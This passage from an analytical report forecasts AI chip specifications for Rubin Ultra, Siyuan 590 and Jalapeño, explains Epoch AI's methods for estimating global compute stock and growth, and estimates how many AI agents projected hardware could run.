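Several of these articles repeat SemiAnalysis, so there are fewer independent sources than articles. But the memory sizes are consistent with the two-die reports. Eight stacks of eight layers hold 192 GB with 3 GB layers and 256 GB with 4 GB layers. Sixteen such stacks would hold 384 or 512 GB.

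Given that Rubin Ultra ships, a reasonable split is 85% for two dies with eight stacks and 15% for the original four dies with 16. The remaining inputs are:

| | Two dies, eight stacks | Four dies, 16 stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 8-bit throughput, adjusted for dies (trillion OP/s) | 17,350 | 34,700 |
| Median ratio | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviation of log ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Median H100e, 90% interval | 9.6 (8.2–11.4) | 17.2 (14.6–20.3) |
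| Median speed per pin (Gbit/s) | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of log speed | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median bandwidth (TB/s), 90% interval | 20.5 (17–25) | 41 (34–50) |

The four-die column uses the record's throughput ratio of 0.98. The two-die column uses 1.10 because half the announced figure is almost exactly Rubin's own, and NVIDIA would want a chip called Ultra to be faster in some way. It may not be faster at 8 bits, since the H200 and GB300 had the same 8-bit peaks as the H100 and GB200 before them. The interval therefore extends slightly below Rubin's 8.8 H100e.

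The pin speed of 10 Gbit/s is a compromise between the 9.375 Gbit/s Rubin reached with HBM4 and the faster speeds HBM4E should allow. Estimating bandwidth from pin speed seems better than applying the record's ratio to the keynote figure, because it starts from memory already shipping.

Combining the two designs gives these forecasts for one package:

- **8-bit throughput:** 9.9 H100e, with a 90% interval of 8.2 to 18.
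- **Memory bandwidth:** 21 TB/s, with a 90% interval of 17 to 43.

Both intervals have very little probability in the middle, between 12 and 14 H100e, because either design would probably miss that range. Extending Rubin's 8.8 H100e for one year at the 47% annual growth of NVIDIA's flagships gives 13, which falls within it. The trend is a useful prior when nothing is known about a chip's design, but here the number of dies matters far more.

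The upper ends of the intervals depend on whether the four-die design has more than a 5% chance. If its chance is 15%, the top of the throughput interval is 18 H100e. If its chance is 4%, the top drops to about 12, while the median barely changes. Someone planning for the worst case should therefore look at the two designs separately. For a fleet total, the mean of 10.8 H100e is the right figure to multiply by the number of chips.

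Drawing the specifications separately would badly distort the ridge point. The medians give similar ridge points for the two designs, 931 operations per byte with two dies and 829 with four. Combining four-die arithmetic with two-die memory would give 1,660, and combining two-die arithmetic with four-die memory would give 465.

NVIDIA's headline figure could still be double the forecast, depending on what it counts as one chip. Wccftech expects NVIDIA to recover the announced performance by placing two-die chips in pairs on a board. If NVIDIA calls each pair one Rubin Ultra, the headline figure would be around 19 H100e, but the forecast for one package would still be right.

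NVIDIA announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027. If there is a 10% chance that no Rubin Ultra ships before the end of 2028, and otherwise a 60% chance of volume shipments by the end of 2027, the chance of shipping on time is 54%. If late shipments have a median delay of four months and a log standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of waiting past August 2028 is about 5%, given that the chip ships. The rack delay threatens a two-die chip less because NVIDIA could put that chip in its existing 72-package rack, though customers would then get a scale-up domain half as large as planned.

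With less memory per package, a large model would also need more chips. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 TB in 4 bits, so they would need eight 192 GB packages, compared with two of the original 1 TB packages.

### Siyuan 590, a chip with conflicting figures

Some chips are on sale but lack a reliable public datasheet. For the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, analysts have three figures that can't all be right:

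| Published figure | Implied 16-bit peak | Implied 8-bit peak | Implied TPP | 8-bit H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 256 | 512 | 4,096 | 0.26 |
| 345 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s | 345 | 690 | 5,520 | 0.35 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 281 | 562 | 4,493 | 0.28 |

The implied figures assume that halving the bit width doubles the speed. That may not hold for this chip, but if its 8-bit peak were only 1.5 times its 16-bit peak, its TPP would be 5,520, not 4,493.

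The Siyuan 590's TPP of 4,493 was probably calculated from a claim that the chip reaches 90% of an A100's performance, since 90% of the A100's TPP of 4,992 is 4,493 to the nearest whole number. If so, the figure is no more precise than that claim, despite its four digits. The 8-bit figure of 512 may also be second-hand, because Cambricon gave the same number for its older Siyuan 290.

There is no good reason to prefer one of the three 8-bit peaks, so their geometric mean is a sensible median estimate. It is 583 trillion operations per second, or 0.29 H100e. The natural logarithms of the three peaks have a standard deviation of 0.15, but 0.2 is safer because the sources may share errors. That gives a 90% interval of 0.21 to 0.41 H100e, so 100,000 chips would be equivalent to 29,000 H100s, give or take about 10,000.

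The figures also fall on both sides of the 4,800 TPP threshold in US export rules, so no single figure is enough to determine whether the chip would exceed it.

### Jalapeño, a chip with results but no peak

OpenAI published benchmark results for Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom, at Hot Chips in August 2026, but public descriptions of the chip omit its peak throughput. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* lists one compute die, six HBM4 stacks with a total of 216 GiB of capacity and 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and a rated power of 700 W.

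OpenAI claims that its Jalapeño chip delivers 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks. Against the GB300, the claimed ratio is 1.7 on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 on Kimi K2.5. The GB300 is rated at 1,400 W, twice Jalapeño's rating, so these ratios imply that each Jalapeño package has 0.75 to 0.85 times the throughput of a GB300. TechRadar similarly puts the GB300 20% to 25% ahead per package.

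There are two rough ways to get from here to H100e:

- **Power.** A GB300 does 3.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt and Rubin does 9.7. At 700 W, those rates give 2,500 to 6,800 trillion, with a geometric mean of about 4,100, or 2.1 H100e.
- **Measured throughput.** Taking 0.8 of the GB300's 2.5 H100e gives 2.0.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because serving speed depends on memory and links as well as arithmetic. A fair estimate of the 8-bit peak is 2.1 H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 3.6. The measured ratio to the GB300 is more useful than this peak for estimating how much serving the chip can do. The chip counts as zero for training because it can't train models, according to *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (Constantin, 2026).

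OpenAI measured the ratio itself, using about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, which is far shorter than an agent's history. The results include neither speculative decoding nor separate chips for prefill and decode. When OpenAI compared Jalapeño with a GB300 that predicts several tokens at once, the peak efficiency lead fell to about 1.5x. OpenAI did not compare Jalapeño with Rubin.

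These results also come from the first version of the silicon. OpenAI expects about 25% more performance per watt from a revised version already being manufactured, and production will ramp up during 2027. At the same 700 W, that would bring Jalapeño roughly level with the GB300 per package.

The bandwidth could still fall before then. Six stacks supplying 15.4 TB/s need 10 Gbit/s per pin, more than the 9.375 Gbit/s that NVIDIA settled on for Rubin. At that speed, Jalapeño would have 14.4 TB/s.

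### Recording and scoring forecasts

A forecast can help improve later ones only if someone can check it. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an article on Rubin's rack, labels each number as a specification, an NVIDIA claim or the writer's hypothesis. These labels help, but each also needs a date and a status. In January 2026, the article labeled Rubin's 2.74-fold gain in memory bandwidth over the GB300 as a specification, but October's revision reduced the gain to 2.4-fold.

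Makers can change a web page without announcing it, as Amir reported of Rubin's specifications, so the forecaster should save a copy of each source. An entry for Rubin Ultra could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 5 December 2026 |
| Quantity | Dense 8-bit peak and memory bandwidth of one package, in the best-selling system |
| Announced basis | 5 EFLOPS and 4,600 TB/s for 144 packages, NVIDIA keynote, March 2025 |
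| Latest roadmap | Rubin Ultra in 2027, NVIDIA earnings call, November 2026 |
| Chance of each design | Two dies 85%, four dies 15% |
| Throughput | 9.9 H100e (8.2–18) |
| Bandwidth | 21 TB/s (17–43) |
| Chance of no product by the end of 2028 | 10% |
| How to settle it | NVIDIA's datasheet three months after volume shipments begin |

The three-month wait is there because NVIDIA revised Rubin's bandwidth after volume shipments had begun.

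The simplest score is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Out of twenty 90% intervals, about 18 should contain the outcome. If the intervals are well calibrated and the forecasts are independent, there is only a 4% chance that 15 or fewer will. Forecasts of several specifications of one chip aren't independent, because a single design change can make them all wrong, so the twenty forecasts should ideally cover many chips.

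Coverage alone rewards intervals that are uselessly wide. The interval score fixes this by charging for width and adding a penalty for a miss. For a 90% interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$, on a log scale:

$$S = \ln\frac{u}{l} + 20 \times \begin{cases} \ln(l/x) & \text{if } x < l \\ 0 & \text{if } l \le x \le u \\ \ln(x/u) & \text{if } x > u \end{cases}$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters saw the 13 TB/s announcement for Rubin in March 2025. One gave an interval of 11 to 16 TB/s and the other gave 10 to 22 TB/s. The outcome was 19.2 TB/s, so the narrow interval scores 4.02, which is 0.37 for its width plus 3.65 for the miss. The wide interval scores 0.79, all for its width. If Rubin had shipped at 13 TB/s, the narrow interval would have scored better, at 0.37 compared with 0.79.

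## From one chip to the world's stock

To get from one chip's rating to a total for a company, a country or the world, an analyst multiplies each model's rating by the number of chips sold and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_i n_i \, s_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of model $i$ and $s_i$ is the model's rating, usually in 8-bit H100-equivalents (H100e). With Epoch AI's sales estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the formula gives:

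| Maker | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.3 |
| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 | 1.0 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 | 0.7 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | 0.7 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 | 1.4 |

NVIDIA sold 38% of the chips but 61% of the computing power. The quarterly totals from the start of 2022 to September 2025 add up to 16.5 million H100e. That fits the "more than 15 million" in The Decoder's January 2026 article *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

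These totals cover chips delivered, including some not yet installed. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but chips sold before 2024 make up less than 10% of the 16.5 million, so scrapping all of them would change the total little.

### Estimating sales from revenue

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, but NVIDIA reports its data-centre computing revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue between chip models, mostly using comments from NVIDIA's earnings calls, and divides each share by an estimated price.

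For example, NVIDIA had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. At $37,000 per B200, that is about 297,000 chips. Of the quarter's 91 days, 65 fell in 2024, so if sales were constant, 212,000 of the chips were sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's figure is 201,000, probably because Epoch AI treats a few percent of computing revenue as software and cloud services.

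Prices are the weak point. Epoch AI uses ranges from press and analyst reports, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in a GB200 system. The ranges are wide partly because NVIDIA sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. The next table shows what $1 billion of revenue buys at Epoch AI's typical prices:

| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
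|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 26,000 |
| H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,000 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 23,000 | 59,000 |

If an analyst wrongly assigns $1 billion to the H100 instead of the B200, the chip count will be 13,000 too high and the computing power 28,000 H100e too low.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue. It estimates the price per chip from production costs plus a profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, and for Huawei on analysts' estimates.

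In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The intervals for NVIDIA chips are narrower, with a ratio of about 1.4 for both the B200 and B300 in the third quarter of 2025. The ratio was 3.3 for Google's new TPUv7.

### Bundled models

NVIDIA doesn't report the H100 and H200 separately, so Epoch AI counts them together. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, so this doesn't affect totals in H100e, but it does affect totals for memory. Epoch AI therefore models the H200's share of sales as an S-curve with three unknowns: when the share reached half, how quickly it rose, and where it levelled off. It draws many random sets of values and gives more weight to those that fit six public clues. Four of the clues are rough figures for the H200's share, which rise from 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 25%, 55% and 85% in the first quarter of 2025.

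Multiplying Epoch AI's figures for Hopper sales by those shares, and assuming the share stays at 85% afterwards, gives about 1.2 million H200s by October 2025. Press reports imply about 1.3 million by the end of 2025. Counting every H200 as an H100 would lower the estimated total memory bandwidth of Hopper chips by 11%, but that of the world's AI chips by only about 2%.

Epoch AI also counts the B100 with the faster B200 because it assumes that few B100s were sold. If that is wrong, NVIDIA sold more Blackwell chips than Epoch AI estimates, with less computing power per chip, so the two errors partly cancel.

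### Checking against NVIDIA's own count

Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell packages by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI's total is 2% lower in chips but 7% lower in H100e, because it includes fewer Blackwells, each of which counts as 2.5 H100s.

The match on Hopper isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI set its 2024 and 2025 prices partly to fit Huang's chip count. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip for 4 million chips. Epoch AI's revenue split assigns Hopper $126 billion, which would imply 5 million chips at that price, but Epoch AI used somewhat higher prices.

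Blackwell is a better test. The upper ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for each quarter add up to 2.97 million chips, just under Huang's 3 million, so the intervals for NVIDIA are probably a little too narrow. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices too high, or missed sales of cheaper standalone chips.

### Five growth rates

| Measure | Growth | Question it answers |
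|---|---|---|
| 8-bit capacity since 2022 | 3.3× a year | How fast has the industry grown over the whole boom? |
| 8-bit capacity sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5× a year | How fast is production growing now? |
| 8-bit capacity of all chips sold to date | 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 | How much more arithmetic is there than a year ago? |
| Memory bandwidth shipped | 4.1× a year | How much faster can the world's chips read weights and caches? |
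| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× in the year to mid-2026 | How many more agents could the chips serve? |

Epoch AI presents 3.3-fold a year as the growth rate of total capacity, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted that rate to quarterly sales. The rate averages a surge in sales with the slower growth that followed. Quarterly sales rose about sixfold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, from 91,000 to 534,000 H100e. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

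After sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. In the year to September 2025, quarterly sales rose 2.9-fold, while the stock, counted as total sales to date, rose 3.3-fold, from 5.0 to 16.5 million H100e. By mid-2026 the stock's growth had slowed to 2.6-fold a year, close to that of sales. About 2.5-fold a year is therefore a better rate for a forecast starting today. Over three years it gives 16-fold growth, compared with 36-fold at the earlier rate of 3.3.

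The higher growth rate for bandwidth is harder to explain. An A100 has 6.5 TB/s of bandwidth per H100e and a GB300 about 3.2, so bandwidth should, if anything, have grown more slowly than arithmetic capacity as new chips replaced the A100. The most likely reason for the higher rate is that it describes a running total that starts from zero in 2022. When 8-bit capacity is counted the same way, the sales that gave 3.3-fold annual growth give 4.4-fold between the end of 2022 and September 2025. The two published rates are therefore weak evidence that chips are gaining bandwidth relative to arithmetic capacity.

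The figure of 4.6 for agents comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also counts memory and the links between chips. If an operator with 100,000 H100s buys 63,000 GB300s, its 8-bit capacity rises 2.6-fold, but its agent capacity rises about 17-fold because the index rates an H100 at only 0.04 of a GB300. The world's figure of 4.6 was much lower because the world's stock already included millions of Blackwells. As H100s become a negligible part of that stock, growth in agent capacity should fall towards growth in arithmetic capacity, unless Rubin chips bring another jump in the index like Blackwell's.

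Before it had the index, Epoch AI estimated a lower growth rate for inference. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) projects 3.4-fold growth a year for a fixed model and request length, on the grounds that arithmetic capacity grows more slowly than bandwidth and will eventually limit inference.

### More chips or better chips

Total capacity can grow because makers sell more chips or because each chip is faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured these two effects separately in 57 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest when they did. The systems' 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year (90% intervals 1.5 to 1.8 and 1.5 to 1.7, respectively).

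More chips and faster chips also contributed about equally to the growth in the largest systems over the period. Summit had 27,648 V100s in January 2019, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast, for a 57-fold gain in total performance.

These rates describe the leading systems, whose owners buy the newest chips. Pilz and colleagues compare their annual growth rate of 1.6-fold with 1.38-fold for 16-bit performance across AI chips in general.

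For the market as a whole, Epoch AI's sales estimates give a very different split between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025:

| What is counted | Growth in number | Growth in H100e per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers, packages | 1.20 | 2.39 | 2.9 |
| NVIDIA only, packages | 0.97 | 2.94 | 2.9 |
| NVIDIA only, compute dies | 1.80 | 1.58 | 2.9 |

NVIDIA sold slightly fewer packages than a year earlier, but almost three times as much computing power. Blackwell has two dies per package, so the number of dies sold rose 80%. A forecast can count either unit as long as the chip specification uses the same one. Dies are better for estimating how much silicon factories can produce, and packages are better for working from sales.

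The split can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. Average performance per chip therefore rose by about 21%, as Google moved to newer models.

### An error budget

An error budget varies one assumption at a time to find which affects the estimate most. The table does this for the 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model, which together equal 10.7 million H100e. Each figure is the highest result divided by the lowest.

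| Assumption | Range | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit count | Bottom or top of Epoch AI's interval in every quarter | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Specification | All Blackwells standalone, or all in GB200 and GB300 systems | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Format | BF16 to 4-bit for training, 8-bit to 4-bit for inference | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 46% for training, measured or ideal for inference | 1.5 | 1.6 |
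| Bandwidth adjustment | 8-bit ratio or inference index, counted in GB300s | – | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Request length | 8,000 or 128,000 input tokens | – | 40 |

For training, the number format matters most. The high case assumes that Hoppers train in FP8 and Blackwells do 85% of their operations in 4 bits. The real range is probably narrower, because utilisation tends to fall in formats with fewer bits, as DeepSeek's FP8 run suggests.

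Independent errors partly cancel, so multiplying all the factors would overstate the range. They combine on a logarithmic scale:

$$f_{\text{total}} = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln f_i)^2}$$

If the analyst knows the format, the combined factor for training is 1.7, and most of it comes from utilisation and the unit count. If the analyst doesn't know the format, the factor is 3.0. Learning which formats the largest developers use would therefore help more than better sales data.

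For inference, the bandwidth adjustment matters more than the number format. By 8-bit operations, the fleet's 10.7 million H100e equal 4.2 million GB300s. By the index, all 4.3 million Hoppers equal only about 170,000 GB300s, and the rest of the total depends on how the GB200 compares with the GB300. H100e treats the two chips as equal, but SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput on a GB300 when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the GB300's larger memory allowed a better set-up. The fleet equals 1.7 million GB300s if SemiAnalysis's ratio is used and 2.7 million if the two chips are treated as equal.

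The effect of this adjustment depends heavily on the reference chip. When the fleet is counted in H100s, the adjustment raises the total from 10.7 million to between 42 and 68 million. A recent chip is a safer unit for inference, because an error in the rating of old chips then has little effect on the total.

The utilisation range comes from Epoch AI's compute-crunch article, which modelled a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6. It first assumed perfect efficiency, then adjusted the model to match 111 benchmark runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. The best fit used 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a 5-millisecond delay per token. This cut the rack's predicted output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The low bandwidth figure also includes time spent moving data between GPUs, which the model doesn't calculate separately.

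Request length has by far the largest effect. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs, could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens. The estimate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and to 0.5 billion with 128,000. Excluding format, which the index probably already covers, the combined factor for inference is about 3 if the request length is known and nearly 50 if it isn't.

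### How many agents the coming chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, extended the calculation from chips to agents. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. They assumed that the supply of stacked memory limits chip production, and used projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalents makers could build. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents each GPU could run at once.

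The estimate for today's most capable models is tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Running day and night, these would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so the range corresponds to 33 to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

Wccftech gives 57.5 agents per GB300 for that model. If Li and Bye used the same figure, their 1.9 billion agents imply 33 million GB300-equivalents. Holding that hardware fixed shows how much depends on the conversion:

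| Basis | Agents per GB300 | Total agents |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, low end | 1 | 33 million |
| Most capable models, high end | 5 | 167 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured on a GB300 | 57.5 | 1.9 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured on an H200 and scaled by H100e | 3.5 | 117 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000 input tokens | 50 | 1.7 billion |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 input tokens | 4 | 140 million |

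The fourth row multiplies the H200's measured 1.4 agents by 2.5, the GB300's 8-bit rating. A forecaster who tracked hardware only in H100e might well do this, and would get a total 16 times too low for the same model on the same chips.

The Kimi rows divide Epoch AI's token estimates by 3.4 million GPUs and by 35 tokens per second per agent, which gives agents per GPU. At 25,000 input tokens, the result is close to the 57.5 measured in a benchmark with an average input of 27,000 tokens. The agreement is encouraging because Epoch AI's estimates come from a model of the hardware, not a benchmark. At 128,000 input tokens, nearer the length of typical coding sessions, the total across all the GPUs falls below 150 million agents. That is too low for agents that reuse most of their earlier input, because Epoch AI's model processes every prompt from scratch.

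The estimate also depends on the required speed per agent. NVIDIA lists 30 tokens per second as the lowest speed target in the test behind the figure of 57.5 agents per GPU, while Artificial Analysis' launch results used 20. Wccftech's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt implies that each GB300 drew about 940 W. At that power, Forkast's 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second would be about 86 agents per GPU. Multiplying 86 by 20 gives roughly 1,700 tokens per second per GPU, as does multiplying 57.5 by 30, so the 57.5 probably refers to the 30-token target. Lowering the required speed to 20 would raise the estimate from 1.9 billion agents to 2.8 billion with the same number of chips.

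Counting future chips by their memory can understate what faster chips can do. Rubin and the GB300 both hold 288 GB, so a Rubin counts as one GB300 even though it has 2.4 times the bandwidth and 3.5 times the 8-bit throughput. If 30% of the memory goes into Rubins and each runs 2.4 times as many agents as a GB300, the total number of agents rises by 42%. NVIDIA's best-case figure of 30 times the throughput per megawatt would raise it much further.

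Extrapolating sales gives a rough check on the hardware. By Epoch AI's count, 3.4 million Blackwells made up about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, which implies a total of 21.5 million H100e. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach 145 million by the end of 2027, equivalent to 57 million GB300s by 8-bit throughput. This is well above 33 million, but the two figures agree if about 30% of the memory goes into Rubins.

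Elliot Stewart calls the 1.9 billion an upper bound in the October 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, and it is better read that way than as a forecast. The memory may be ready before the data centres are, developers also need chips for training, and customers might not want that many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the hardware served paying users at current prices, the most capable models would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' annualised revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.
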